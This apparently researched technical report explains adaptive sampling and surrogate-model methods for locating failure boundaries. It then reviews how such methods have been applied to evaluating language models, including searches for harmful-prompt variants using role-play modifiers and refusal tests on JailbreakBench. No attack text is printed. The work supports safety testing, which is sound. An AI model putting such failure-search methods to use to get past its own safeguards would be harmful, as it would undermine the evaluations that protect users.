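Adaptive sampling uses earlier results to choose each new test, so most tests end up near the failure boundary. When there is one sharp boundary along a single setting, ten adaptively chosen tests can locate it to within 3%, while ten evenly spaced tests leave it uncertain by a factor of two. With several settings, engineers fit a surrogate model to the test results and use its predictions to choose the next test. These methods have worked well on engineering problems with a handful of inputs, but most assume a simulation that gives the same answer every time for the same inputs.

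### Bisection

Suppose a model fails in 2% of runs at every context length up to some unknown point between 1,000 and 1 million tokens, and in 40% of runs at every longer length. Evaluators run the model 30 times at each length they test and call that length unsafe if six or more runs fail.

Bisection starts by testing both ends of the range of lengths, then repeatedly tests the midpoint between the longest length found safe and the shortest found unsafe. The table shows this search for a cliff at 40,000 tokens, with midpoints calculated on a logarithmic scale.

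| Test | Length (tokens) | Result | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Safe | |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | Unsafe | 1,000 to 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 31,623 | Safe | 31,623 to 1,000,000 |
| 4 | 177,828 | Unsafe | 31,623 to 177,828 |
| 5 | 74,989 | Unsafe | 31,623 to 74,989 |
| 6 | 48,697 | Unsafe | 31,623 to 48,697 |
| 7 | 39,242 | Safe | 39,242 to 48,697 |
| 8 | 43,715 | Unsafe | 39,242 to 43,715 |
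| 9 | 41,418 | Unsafe | 39,242 to 41,418 |
| 10 | 40,315 | Unsafe | 39,242 to 40,315 |

After 300 runs, the upper end of the gap is only 2.7% above the lower end. A grid of ten lengths evenly spaced on the same scale would also take 300 runs, but would only place the cliff between 21,544 and 46,416 tokens. To match the precision of bisection, the grid would need 257 lengths and 7,710 runs.

Any of the ten calls could be wrong. At a failure rate of 2%, the chance of six or more failures in 30 runs is about 0.0025%. At 40%, the chance of five or fewer failures is 0.57%. Seven of the lengths in the table are unsafe, so the chance of at least one wrong call is about 3.9%.

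An early mistake causes the largest error because bisection never returns to a part of the range it has ruled out. If the model passed at 177,828 tokens by luck, the search would continue above that length, find only unsafe lengths, and settle on 177,828 as the boundary. Evaluators can guard against this by repeating the runs at the two lengths on either side of the final estimate. In this example, a second batch at 177,828 tokens would fail 99.4% of the time.

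Bisection is also slow in calendar time, because each test has to wait for the previous result, while evaluators can run a whole grid at once. As a compromise, evaluators can test three evenly spaced lengths per round, which cuts the gap to a quarter each time. Four rounds, or 12 lengths in total, give the same precision as eight rounds of one length each.

A more serious limitation is that bisection needs one safe end and one unsafe end. If the model fails only between 30,000 and 50,000 tokens, both ends of the tested range are safe and bisection cannot start. If the failure rate crosses the limit several times, bisection finds one crossing and does not reveal the others. Evaluators therefore still need to test a coarse grid first, and can then bisect every gap that has one safe end and one unsafe end.

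When the failure rate rises gradually with length, the cut-off of six failures also affects where the search settles. It would settle where the true failure rate is about 19%, because a length with that rate is as likely to be called unsafe as safe. An evaluator with a limit of 5% would need a lower cut-off and many more runs per length, because 30 runs at a 5% rate produce only 1.5 failures on average.

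### How much can adaptive sampling gain?

Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes probabilistic bisection, which can recover from wrong answers. It keeps a probability for every possible position of the boundary and never rules out half the range. After each test, it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule and places the next test at the median.

Suppose that each test result is right 80% of the time and that the first test, in the middle of the range, comes back unsafe. The probability that the boundary lies in the lower half rises from 50% to 80%. The next test is 31.25% of the way along the range, the point with half the probability on each side. Ordinary bisection would test at 25%. If later results contradict the first, the probability that the boundary lies in the upper half rises again, and later tests move back toward that half.

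This approach gains less over a fixed grid when the chance of an "unsafe" answer changes more gradually at the boundary. If the chance jumps there, the error of a closely related method shrinks exponentially with the number of tests $n$, while the error with fixed tests shrinks only in proportion to $1/n$. If the chance instead crosses 50% in a straight line, answers near the boundary are almost random, and the error shrinks at best in proportion to $1/n$ with adaptive tests and $n^{-2/3}$ with fixed ones. Halving the error then takes twice as many adaptive tests, or 2.8 times as many fixed ones.

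The boundary is a point with one setting, a curve with two and a surface with three. In *Faster Rates in Regression via Active Learning*, Castro, Willett and Nowak studied functions of $d$ continuous settings that are constant except for jumps along such boundaries. With $n$ noisy measurements, the squared error can shrink no faster than $n^{-1/d}$ for fixed sampling and $n^{-1/(d-1)}$ for adaptive sampling, which is the fixed-sampling limit for a problem with one fewer setting.

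They also describe a practical two-step method. The preview step spreads half the tests evenly across the whole space to roughly locate the boundary, and the refinement step places the other half close to it. The error shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/(d-1+1/d)}$, and more rounds of refinement bring the rate closer to the limit. The table uses these rates to show the increase in tests needed to halve the error, leaving out logarithmic factors.

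| Settings | Fixed sampling | Two-step method | Adaptive limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8 times | 2 times |
| 3 | 8 times | 5.0 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 32 times | 18 times | 16 times |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 549 times | 512 times |

Adaptive sampling therefore helps a lot with two or three settings, but it does not make ten settings manageable. The two-step method also depends on the preview, because any stretch of boundary the preview misses gets no extra tests later. To reduce that risk, Castro and colleagues divide the space into cells in several slightly shifted ways, so that a boundary running along the edges of one set of cells cuts through the cells of another.

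When a function is equally smooth everywhere, adaptive sampling provably cannot reduce error at a faster rate than a good fixed design. An evaluator who expects failure rates to change slowly can therefore spread tests evenly and lose little. Adaptive sampling is useful when failure rates might change abruptly between nearby settings.

### Gaussian processes

To search several settings at once, evaluators need predictions at untested configurations and some measure of how far to trust them. A Gaussian process provides both. It begins with a prior, a probability distribution over possible functions before any tests. The prior usually has a mean of zero and a kernel $k(x, x')$, which sets how strongly the values at two configurations should be related. Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, use a kernel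 that decays with distance:

$$k(x, x') = s^2 e^{-|x - x'|/\ell}.$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the function before testing, and the length scale $\ell$ sets how far from a tested setting the result still affects predictions.

After $n$ tests with results $y_n$, the prediction at a new configuration $x$ is a normal distribution. Booth and Renganathan (2025), in *Two-stage Design for Failure Probability Estimation with Gaussian Process Surrogates*, give the standard formulas for its mean and variance, which in matrix notation are

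$$\mu_n(x) = k_n(x)^\top K_n^{-1} y_n, \qquad \sigma_n^2(x) = k(x,x) - k_n(x)^\top K_n^{-1} k_n(x).$$

The vector $k_n(x)$ holds the kernel values between $x$ and each tested configuration, and the matrix $K_n$ holds the values for each pair of tested configurations. The mean is a weighted sum of past results in which tests near $x$ usually count most. The variance starts at its prior value and falls as tests accumulate near $x$.

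Suppose that a single test, at 10,000 tokens, gave a value of 2. Let $s = 1$ and let $\ell$ be a tenfold change in context length.

| Length (tokens) | Correlation with the test | Predicted mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 20,000 | 0.74 | 1.48 | 0.67 |
| 100,000 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| 1 million | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

At 1 million tokens, the prediction has almost returned to the prior, because a test so far away carries little information.

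The standard deviation at the tested length is zero because the formulas treat each result as exact. That suits a deterministic simulation, but a failure rate estimated from 30 runs has sampling error. Adding the variance of that error to the diagonal of $K_n$ stops the model from fitting chance variation as if it were real.

Moss and colleagues chose their kernel because it lets neighbouring values differ more than some smoother kernels do. But an ordinary Gaussian process applies the same kernel everywhere, and Booth and Renganathan note that it can't accurately model functions that shift abruptly from one regime to another. They used a deep Gaussian process for a test function with flat areas separated by a steep drop, a shape much like that of a failure rate that changes suddenly. A deep Gaussian process first stretches and compresses the inputs so that one kernel can suit the whole space.

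### How AK-MCS chooses the next test

Reliability engineers call Gaussian process modelling Kriging. Echard and colleagues combined it with random sampling in 2011 in a method called active Kriging Monte Carlo simulation, or AK-MCS. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, found that many later methods change only one or two of its parts. As before, $g(x)$ is above zero where the system is safe and at or below zero where it fails. The method has six steps:

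1. Draw a large set of candidate configurations from the distribution expected in use. This costs almost nothing, because nobody runs the system on them yet.
2. Run the system on a small initial design, usually tens of configurations spread across the space.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to all the results so far.
4. Estimate the failure probability as the share of candidates whose predicted mean is at or below zero.
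5. Calculate a score for every candidate, $U(x) = |\mu(x)|/\sigma(x)$.
6. If every score is above 2, stop. Otherwise, run the candidate with the lowest score and return to step 3.

The score $U$ is the number of standard deviations between the prediction and the boundary. If the Gaussian process's predictive distribution is correct, the
probability that its prediction puts a candidate on the wrong side of the boundary is $\Phi(-U)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

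Suppose that the limit on the failure rate is 5%, so $g(x)$ is 5% minus the failure rate, and that the surrogate makes these predictions for three candidates:

| Candidate | Predicted failure rate | Mean of $g$ (points) | Standard deviation (points) | $U$ | Chance of the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 tokens, no tools | 4% | 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.3% |
| 60,000 tokens, code execution | 8% | −3 | 4 | 0.75 | 22.7% |
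| 300,000 tokens, browser | 23% | −18 | 8 | 2.25 | 1.2% |

The next test goes to the second candidate. The first candidate's predicted rate is closer to the limit, but earlier tests have already made that estimate precise. The third candidate's rate is the most uncertain, but its predicted value is so far above the limit that a more precise estimate would be unlikely to fall below it.

Under this stopping rule, the search ends once every candidate has at most a 2.28% chance of being misclassified, according to the surrogate. Moustapha and colleagues call this extremely conservative, because a few uncertain candidates can keep the search going long after the estimated failure probability has settled. Other rules stop the search when that estimate becomes stable or when the bounds around it are narrow enough. A stability rule can stop the search too soon if the first surrogate is poor, and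 all these rules rely on the surrogate's predictions in regions the search has never explored.

Booth and Renganathan use a different score, the entropy of the pass/fail prediction. If $\pi$ is the predicted probability of failure at a candidate, the entropy is

$$H = -\pi \log \pi - (1-\pi)\log(1-\pi).$$

Entropy is highest at $\pi = 0.5$. With a Gaussian process, entropy depends only on $U$, so the candidate with the highest entropy also has the lowest $U$. Always choosing that candidate tends to cluster the tests, so the search methods are designed to pick other points with high but not maximal entropy while the surrogate is still learning the boundary.

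They also found that this learning soon levels off. In one example with two inputs, the surrogate's estimate of the failure probability was about as good after 100 tests as after 150. Their method checks the estimate after every ten tests. It stops searching for the boundary once the tests have found at least ten failures and two successive changes in the estimate are smaller than the random error of the sample used to calculate it. It then runs the remaining tests on the candidates with the highest entropy and replaces the surrogate's predictions for them with the true results.

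The source of the first tests also matters. Booth and Renganathan could not get even reasonable results when they drew all of these tests from the distribution of inputs in use, because almost none fell in or near the rare failure regions. An evaluator who starts from typical user traffic could have the same problem.

### Bayesian safety validation for pass/fail tests

AK-MCS needs a graded value of $g(x)$, but some systems return only a pass or a fail. Moss and colleagues developed Bayesian safety validation for these systems. It fits a Gaussian process to the log-odds of failure and converts the predictions back into probabilities with the logistic function. A pass is a failure probability of 0 and a fail is a probability of 1. Both have infinite log-odds, so the method first changes them to $\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the log-odds are −4.6 for a pass and 4.6 for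 a fail.

Each round runs three tests, one per learning function. Let $\hat p(x)$ be the predicted probability of failure at configuration $x$, $\sigma(x)$ the uncertainty of that prediction, $w(x)$ the share of use at $x$, and $t$ the round number.

Uncertainty exploration picks the configuration with the highest value of

$$\sigma(x)\,w(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

It looks for configurations where the surrogate's predictions are uncertain. The influence of $w(x)$ fades at a rate set by the constant $\alpha$, so early rounds favour common configurations and later rounds treat all configurations more equally.

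Boundary refinement picks the highest value of

$$\left[\hat p(x)\,(1-\hat p(x)) + \lambda\sigma(x)\right] w(x)^{1/(\alpha t)}.$$

The product $\hat p(1-\hat p)$ is 0.25 where the predicted failure probability is 50% and 0.09 where it is 90%, so these tests cluster along the predicted boundary. Moss and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, which gives a small bonus for uncertainty.

Failure region sampling randomly picks a configuration that the surrogate predicts will fail, giving more weight to common ones. Testing these configurations confirms the failures that matter most in use.

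Moss and colleagues compared several combinations of the functions, using 90 tests per combination, to see what each function contributes. The test problem had two separate square failure regions, one less likely to occur in use than the other.

| Learning functions | Share of tests that failed | Error in the estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration only | 4% | 4.4% |
| Boundary refinement only | 41% | 93.7% |
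| Failure sampling only | 71% | 21.7% |
| All three | 30% | 3.6% |

Boundary refinement did badly alone because it can keep sampling the edge of one failure region without ever searching for another. Exploration alone was nearly as accurate as all three together, and with only five repetitions the difference may be due to chance. The full method's clearer advantage is that it found about seven times as many failures, which developers can study and fix.

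The adaptive method also outperformed a fixed grid, though not always by much. With 999 tests, the grid's estimate was off by 58% on one test problem and 26% on another, while the adaptive method's was within 1% on both. On a third problem, the grid was off by 0.3% and the adaptive method by 0.1%. Both methods used the same surrogate and calculated the estimate the same way, so the difference came from where the tests were placed.

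Moss and colleagues then applied the method to a neural network that detects runways in camera images, which the company Xwing was developing for an autonomous cargo aircraft. They varied the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway in a flight simulator, and counted a missed runway as a failure. The search found 571 failures in 999 tests, in several separate regions. They weighted each approach by how often it should occur and estimated a failure probability of 0.58%. At that rate, 999 tests of ordinary approaches would have found only about six failures. The estimate settled after just over 400 tests. Nobody knows the system's true failure boundary, so the estimate's accuracy is unknown.

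Moss and colleagues also tested one system whose results vary between runs, as a language model's do. It was a simulated agent that has to work out its own position. When only about 0.04% of ordinary runs failed, about 9% of the adaptive tests produced failures, and the estimated failure rate was steadier than with direct sampling. When 15% of ordinary runs failed, the two methods' estimates were about equally good.

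The method places the boundary at a 50% chance of failure, which is far too high for most safety limits. Lowering the threshold on the surrogate's output is not enough if each test is a single run. When a Gaussian process averages many single results, it averages their log-odds, so with $\epsilon = 0.01$ it would estimate a true failure rate of 5% as about 0.6%. It is safer to run each configuration many times, fit the surrogate to the measured failure rate (which the method also accepts), and then search for the 5% boundary.

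### From a boundary to a failure probability

Once engineers have a map of the failure region $F$, they usually want to know how often the system will enter it. If configurations in use follow the distribution $w(x)$, the probability is

$$P_F = \Pr_{x \sim w}(x \in F).$$

For a language model, this is the share of use in configurations above the limit. It differs from the overall failure rate because a run in one of those configurations may still be safe.

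The direct approach is to draw configurations from $w(x)$ and count how many lie in the failure region. With $N$ draws, the relative standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-P_F}{N P_F}}.$$

For $P_F = 0.1\%$, bringing this down to 10% takes 99,900 draws. That is impractical if each draw requires running a language model many times, but easy if a surrogate predicts the results instead.

Importance sampling reduces the number of draws by taking them from another distribution, the proposal $q(x)$, which visits the failure region more often. Each failure then gets a weight to correct for the oversampling:

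$$P_F = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\mathbf{1}_F(x)\,\frac{w(x)}{q(x)}\right].$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}_F(x)$ is 1 inside the failure region and 0 outside it. Suppose that the region accounts for 0.1% of use, but half the draws from the proposal land there, in the same proportions as in use. Each failure then has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. If 50 of 100 draws fail, the estimate is $50 \times 0.002/100 = 0.1\%$, and its relative standard error is 10%. Sampling directly from use would take 99,900 draws to reach the same relative standard error.

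However, choosing a good proposal requires knowing roughly where the failures are. The ideal proposal would draw only from the failure region, and a single draw would give the exact failure probability, but engineers would need to know that probability already to construct it. A badly chosen proposal can make the estimate less precise than direct sampling would.

Subset simulation approaches a rare failure through a series of less rare ones. It might start with 1,000 random configurations and keep the 10% with the lowest values of $g(x)$. It then makes small random changes to those to generate new configurations that are at least as close to failure, keeps the worst 10% again, and repeats this until it reaches the failure region. The failure probability is the product of the fractions kept at each step, so four steps of 10% give $0.1^4 = 0.01\%$. This takes about 4,000 tests, whereas 4,000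 random configurations would contain 0.4 failures on average.

To use subset simulation, evaluators need to know which safe configurations are closest to failing. They can tell from a measured failure rate, and possibly from a judge's score on a scale from 1 to 5, but not from a single pass or fail result.

All three methods need $w(x)$. Moss and colleagues stress that their estimate for the runway detector depends largely on the assumed distribution of approaches, which developers could learn from flight data. An AI company could estimate $w(x)$ from its usage logs, but outside evaluators usually cannot. They can still look for the boundary, because it does not depend on how people use the model. With an accurate map of the failure region, the company could later calculate the probability of failure for each product or customer without running new tests. No such distribution describes an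 attacker, who may deliberately choose the worst configuration.

### Thirty-nine strategies on twenty problems

Researchers have proposed many combinations of surrogate, estimation method, learning function and stopping rule. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 of them on 20 problems, most with 15 repetitions. The problems had 2 to 100 inputs and failure probabilities from about 3% to about one in ten million. Most were mathematical formulas, and two used a simulation of a transmission tower.

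Each search began with two tests per input, with a minimum of ten, and could then add at most 100 tests plus ten per input. A search over the six settings in the earlier grid of 640 configurations would therefore use at most 172 tests. At 500 runs per configuration, that is at most 86,000 runs, compared with 320,000 for the full grid.

The most reliable strategy overall combined subset simulation, the score $U$ and PC-Kriging (a Gaussian process with a polynomial trend), though no strategy was best on every problem. The next table shows how each part of the method performed.

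| Part | Best overall | With 20 or more inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | PC-Kriging | Ordinary Gaussian processes did noticeably worse, while purely polynomial surrogates improved |
| Estimation | Subset simulation, by a small margin | Subset simulation lost some accuracy, and importance sampling lost more |
| Learning function | $U$ | $U$ held up, but an older alternative, the expected feasibility function, became much worse |
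| Stopping rule | Narrow bounds for accuracy, stability for saving tests | Bounds were hard to narrow because the surrogate's uncertainty barely shrank |

Very small failure probabilities made almost every method less accurate. One of the three hardest problems had only two inputs but four separate failure regions and a failure probability of about 0.00008%, and another had 100 inputs. Standard importance sampling failed on both even when it could run the true function without limit, partly because it centred its samples on the single most likely failure point. Moustapha and colleagues concluded that the surrogate was never the main reason a method failed in their tests.

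Their preferred combination was also the most accurate and efficient entry on 24 of 27 problems in a blind contest organised by TNO, a Dutch research organisation. The nine competing groups could submit inputs and receive results but could not see the functions that produced them.

The benchmark measures error in the reliability index $\beta$, defined by $P_F = \Phi(-\beta)$, which makes some results look better than they would if it measured error in the failure probability $P_F$. When it ranks strategies by the number of tests, it accepts errors of up to 5% in $\beta$. If the true index is 3.5, the failure probability is 0.023%, but an estimate of $\beta$ that is 5% too low gives 0.044%, nearly twice as high.

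Most language model evaluations would vary fewer than 20 settings, the range where these methods did best. But the benchmark's functions had continuous inputs and noise-free outputs. Noise and categorical settings, such as tool sets, could change which strategy works best.

### Using every test twice

Engineers who combine surrogates with importance sampling often split the testing budget. They use some tests to train the surrogate, use the surrogate to choose a proposal distribution, and use the remaining tests to estimate the failure probability. Booth and Renganathan criticised this approach in 2025 because the estimate ignores the tests that trained the surrogate and nobody knows how best to divide the budget. They also objected that the estimate depends on an arbitrary choice of proposal, so two proposals that happened to produce the same tests and results could give different estimates.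 With only a few hundred tests, they found importance sampling too variable and preferred to count the failures that the surrogate predicted.

A year later, Renganathan and Booth returned to importance sampling in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation* (2026). Their method uses every test both to train the surrogate and to estimate the probability of failure. In each round, the surrogate predicts the chance of failure across a large sample of inputs, and the method builds a proposal distribution concentrated where failures look likely. It draws most of the new tests from that distribution and a slowly shrinking share from the ordinary distribution of inputs, in case the surrogate has missed a region where failures occur.

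The final estimate has two parts:

$$P_F = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\mathbf{1}_{\hat F}(x)\frac{w(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\text{surrogate's estimate}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_q\left[\left(\mathbf{1}_F(x) - \mathbf{1}_{\hat F}(x)\right)\frac{w(x)}{q(x)}\right]}_{\text{correction from real tests}}.$$

Here $\hat F$ is the failure region that the surrogate predicts. The first part needs no real tests, so the method can estimate it precisely with a very large sample. The second part uses the real tests to measure how often the surrogate is wrong, and in which direction. If the surrogate's estimate is 0.12% and the tests show that it overstates the probability by 0.02 percentage points, the corrected estimate is 0.10%.

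In a test problem with four separate failure regions, the first five tests missed three of them, but the search had found all four by the 45th test. The estimated failure probability settled after about 100 tests when the true probability was 0.2%, and after about 200 when it was 0.009%. For a loaded beam with four uncertain inputs and a failure probability of 0.035%, about 75 tests were enough. The new method was more accurate than an earlier adaptive method and several ways of splitting the budget. Renganathan and Booth did not compare it with their 2025 method, so it is unclear which of the two an evaluator with a few hundred tests should choose.

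They proved that the proposal converges to the ideal one as the number of tests grows without limit, but this does not guarantee that it will be close after 200 tests. They also list discontinuities, discrete inputs and large numbers of inputs as weaknesses, and the method requires a known distribution of inputs. A language model would present three of these difficulties at once if its behavior changed abruptly at some setting, its inputs included a choice of tool sets, and it had no public usage data.

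## What have these methods found in language models?

Researchers have used surrogate models and adaptive sampling to test language models with fewer runs, mainly by choosing among prompts, repeated runs or possible outputs. None of the studies below fits a surrogate over temperature, context length, effort or tools. The largest savings were 8 to 65 times fewer tests, for estimating an average score, and there were no savings on harmful prompts that the model nearly always refused.

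### Estimating an average from a few prompts

Evaluators often have earlier models' results on the benchmark they plan to use. *ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, used such results to build a Gaussian process over prompts, where each prompt scores 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. An ordinary Gaussian process assumes that nearby points have similar values, but ProEval uses earlier models' results to estimate which prompts models tend to fail together. If models that fail prompt A usually fail prompt B too, a new model's failure on A raises its predicted chance of failing B, even if the two prompts look unrelated. For prompts that no model has answered, ProEval compares their meaning instead.

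ProEval then picks the questions that should most reduce the uncertainty in the average score. In this kind of Gaussian process, that uncertainty depends on which questions evaluators ask, not on how the model answers. Evaluators can therefore choose the whole set in advance and run it in parallel, so this part of ProEval works like a well-designed fixed test rather than adaptive sampling.

The experiments covered 16 models and nine benchmarks. For each model, the table compares ProEval with random sampling after testing 1% of a benchmark's questions (13 to 15 questions here). ProEval's figures come from the version that uses other models' scores on the same questions.

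| Model and benchmark | Error with random sampling (points) | Error with ProEval (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, law questions | 6.3 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, school mathematics | 4.0 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, toxic messages | 6.4 | 0.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, safety of conversations | 6.0 | 18.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B, school mathematics | 6.3 | 29.8 |

The 8- to 65-fold reduction in questions comes from tests of Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks. ProEval often came within one point of the true average after one or two questions, because the earlier models' results already gave a close estimate. The measure counts the fewest questions needed to get that close, but the estimate can become less accurate as more questions are added. At the 1% budget, ProEval's error was between 1.3 and 1.6 points on three of the four benchmarks.

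The last two rows show what happens when a model differs from its predecessors. ProEval guards against this by giving no estimate if fewer than three earlier models resemble the new one. In 78 trials, this safeguard withheld 17 estimates and cut the average error from 3.9 to 2.7 points. But an evaluator looking for a new kind of failure is most interested in models that do not behave like earlier ones, and for these ProEval may give no estimate.

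Four of the nine benchmarks concern safety. In these, the models rated messages, conversations or images, and the score measured how well their labels agreed with people's. The scores don't measure whether a model behaves safely, because a model could rate harmful content accurately and still produce it.

Huang and colleagues also prove a theorem about their estimate. Let $\hat S_t$ be the estimated average after $t$ questions with the learned prior, and $S_t$ the estimate that the true prior would give. With probability $1-\delta$,

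$$|\hat S_t - S_t| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{M\,(\kappa+\sigma^2)\,\left(1+t+2A+2\sqrt{At}-2/N\right)}{\delta\,(N-t-2)}}, \qquad A = \log(4M/\delta).$$

Here $M$ is the number of questions in the benchmark, $N$ is the number of earlier models, $\kappa$ is the largest prior variance, and $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance. The theorem assumes that $N$ is much larger than $t$, that every earlier model answered the same questions, that the noise is normally distributed, and that all the models' scores come from one Gaussian process.

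The bound is far too loose for the experiments. With 15 earlier models, 1,319 mathematics questions, one question tested, 95% confidence and $\kappa+\sigma^2 = 0.25$, it allows an error of 264, although an average score cannot exceed 1. Evaluators would need about 840,000 earlier models to bring the bound down to 1. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ has to grow faster than $M$ for the bound to be useful. They suggest that developers could reach large numbers of models by counting the many versions they save during training. The estimate is "unbiased" in the theorem only relative to the estimate from the true prior. The theorem does not cover a model that breaks the assumption of a shared Gaussian process, as Gemma 3 12B may have done.

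### Prompts that a model passes half the time

A prompt that a model always passes reveals little about how close the model is to failing. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*, therefore propose Dynamic Boundary Evaluation, which looks for prompts that a model passes about 50% of the time. It places models and prompts on one scale with the Rasch model, a formula from educational testing:

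$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\beta)}}.$$

The model's ability is $\theta$ and the prompt's difficulty is $\beta$. The information one run gives about $\theta$ is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is 0.25 at a pass rate of 50% and 0.0099 at 99%, so one run of a prompt passed 50% of the time gives about as much information as 25 runs of one passed 99% of the time.

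The search combines plain requests with modifiers that make them harder to handle safely, such as a role-play frame. For refusal of harmful requests, there are 875 requests and 397 modifiers, which give about 9 billion combinations with three modifiers each. The method gives each combination a reward of $1-2|\hat p-0.5|$, where $\hat p$ is the measured pass rate. A prompt with a pass rate of 50% gets 1, and one that the model always passes or always fails gets 0. The search adds modifiers if prompts are too easy and removes some if they are too hard.

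Wang and colleagues set the difficulty scale for their bank of prompts using nine reference models, each of which replied 40 times to each prompt. They evaluate a new model on prompts from this bank and search for new prompts only if the model falls outside the bank's range. They report that the resulting evaluation covers a wider range of models than fixed benchmarks do, without scores bunching at either end.

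A 50% pass rate is too low to be a safety limit. Under the Rasch model, a language model fails a prompt 5% of the time if the prompt's difficulty is 2.94 units below the language model's ability, so evaluators could in principle calculate the 5% failure boundary from the 50% one. That calculation assumes that the formula still holds at difficulties far from those of the tested prompts.

Such prompts could still be sensitive tests for comparing settings. Suppose a longer context lowers a model's ability to resist harmful requests by one unit. A prompt that the model used to pass 99% of the time would drop to 97.3%, which is hard to detect, but one that it used to pass 50% of the time would drop to 26.9%, which 40 runs at each length would probably reveal. Wang and colleagues did not vary the context length in this way.

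### Choosing which prompts to repeat

Even with good prompts, evaluators have to decide how many times to run each one. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026) use earlier results to decide this. They estimate how many prompts in a benchmark have a pass rate above a threshold $\nu$. A pass can be any desired behaviour, including a refusal.

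Each pass rate starts with a Beta prior, a standard distribution for unknown probabilities. If prompt $m$ has passed $r_m$ of $n_m$ runs, its pass rate $\theta_m$ has the distribution

$$\theta_m \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha + r_m,\; \beta + n_m - r_m),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ describe the prior. Let $\gamma_m$ be the probability that $\theta_m$ exceeds $\nu$. The variance of the number of prompts above the threshold is

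$$\sum_m \gamma_m(1-\gamma_m).$$

A prompt contributes 0.25 to this sum when it is equally likely to be above or below the threshold, and almost nothing once it is clear which side it is on. The simplest version of the method, called greedy, always runs the prompt whose next result should reduce the sum most. Kher and colleagues compared greedy with running every prompt equally often.

The greedy method needed 43–44% fewer runs on the two sets of agent tasks: 15 household tasks in a text simulation and 27 questions that required web searches. The web questions took about 8 runs each on average instead of 14. A single run with greedy decoding passed 17 of the 27 web questions, but repeated runs suggested that only about six had a pass rate above 90%.

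The advantage of greedy allocation over equal allocation on agent tasks depends on how one measures error. Kher and colleagues measured the distance from the answer that their Bayesian model would give after 20 runs of every task. By that measure, after an average of ten runs per task, equal allocation had about three times the error of greedy allocation. When error was measured against a simple count of tasks whose observed pass rate exceeded the threshold, equal allocation had only 2% more error than greedy allocation on the household tasks and 11% more on the web questions. That count is noisy with 20 runs per task. The experiment therefore shows that greedy allocation quickly reaches the answer the model would give after 20 runs of every task, but not that this answer is close to the truth.

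### Why the method saved nothing on refusals

Kher and colleagues also ran 100 harmful prompts from JailbreakBench on GPT-4o-mini. With the threshold set at a 95% refusal rate, the greedy method saved no runs. At thresholds of 80% or lower, it saved 54–84% of the runs on the same prompts.

The difference comes from how long it takes to confirm a high refusal rate. If every refusal rate is equally likely at the start (a uniform prior), then after $n$ refusals in a row, the probability that the rate exceeds $\nu$ is $1-\nu^{n+1}$.

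| Refusals in a row | Probability that the refusal rate exceeds 80% | Probability that it exceeds 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91.4% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 99.1% | 65.9% |
| 50 | over 99.9% | 92.7% |

At the 80% threshold, ten or twenty runs are enough to decide most prompts, and the method can use the remaining runs on the few that are still uncertain. At the 95% threshold, even prompts that the model has always refused are still uncertain after 50 runs. Nearly every prompt then needs more runs, so choosing between them helps little.

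A minimum refusal rate of 95% is the same as a maximum failure rate of 5% if every non-refusal counts as a failure. The one comparison without a saving is therefore the closest to a real safety test, and stricter limits would make the problem worse. Suppose that one of 100 configurations fails 2% of the time and the others never fail. There is an 82% chance that ten runs of the unsafe configuration would all be safe. Until it first fails, its results look the same as those of the safe configurations, so a method that treats each configuration separately has no basis for favouring it.

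The greedy method can even delay the discovery. After 200 runs on JailbreakBench, it had tried only 51% of the prompts on average, and it took about 400 runs to try them all. Equal allocation would have tried every prompt within the first 100 runs. An evaluator could prevent this delay by running every prompt once before using the greedy method to allocate the rest of the runs.

Rare failures can still be serious. Kher and colleagues estimate a 90% probability that at least one of the harmful prompts is refused less than 2% of the time. Equal allocation would find such a prompt almost immediately because it fails on nearly every run. A prompt or configuration that fails only occasionally is much harder to find. Until it first fails, adaptive sampling can help only if results from other prompts or configurations provide a clue. Kher and colleagues' model treats prompts as independent, so results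 from one prompt provide no clue about another. A surrogate model can use such clues, but only if the failures share a pattern it can learn.

### Searching for failures directly

ProEval has a second mode that does adapt to results and looks for failures instead of estimating an average. It tests the prompt with the most uncertain score among those that its Gaussian process predicts are likely to fail. A language model can also write new prompts that resemble the likely failures.

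Huang and colleagues tested this mode only on yes-or-no reasoning questions and school mathematics, not on harmful requests. The main target was Gemini 2.5 Flash at temperature 0. When ProEval chose from existing questions, 48% of its reasoning questions led to wrong answers, compared with 17% of randomly chosen ones. In mathematics, the figures were 30% and 7%.

Results for newly written questions were less consistent. When Gemini 3 Pro imitated questions that ProEval had selected, the failure rate was 28% in mathematics, compared with 7% for questions written without guidance. In reasoning, the rate was 40% with imitation and 30% without guidance. A version that also spread the questions over different topics had a lower failure rate than unguided writing in reasoning, at 26%, but a higher one in mathematics.

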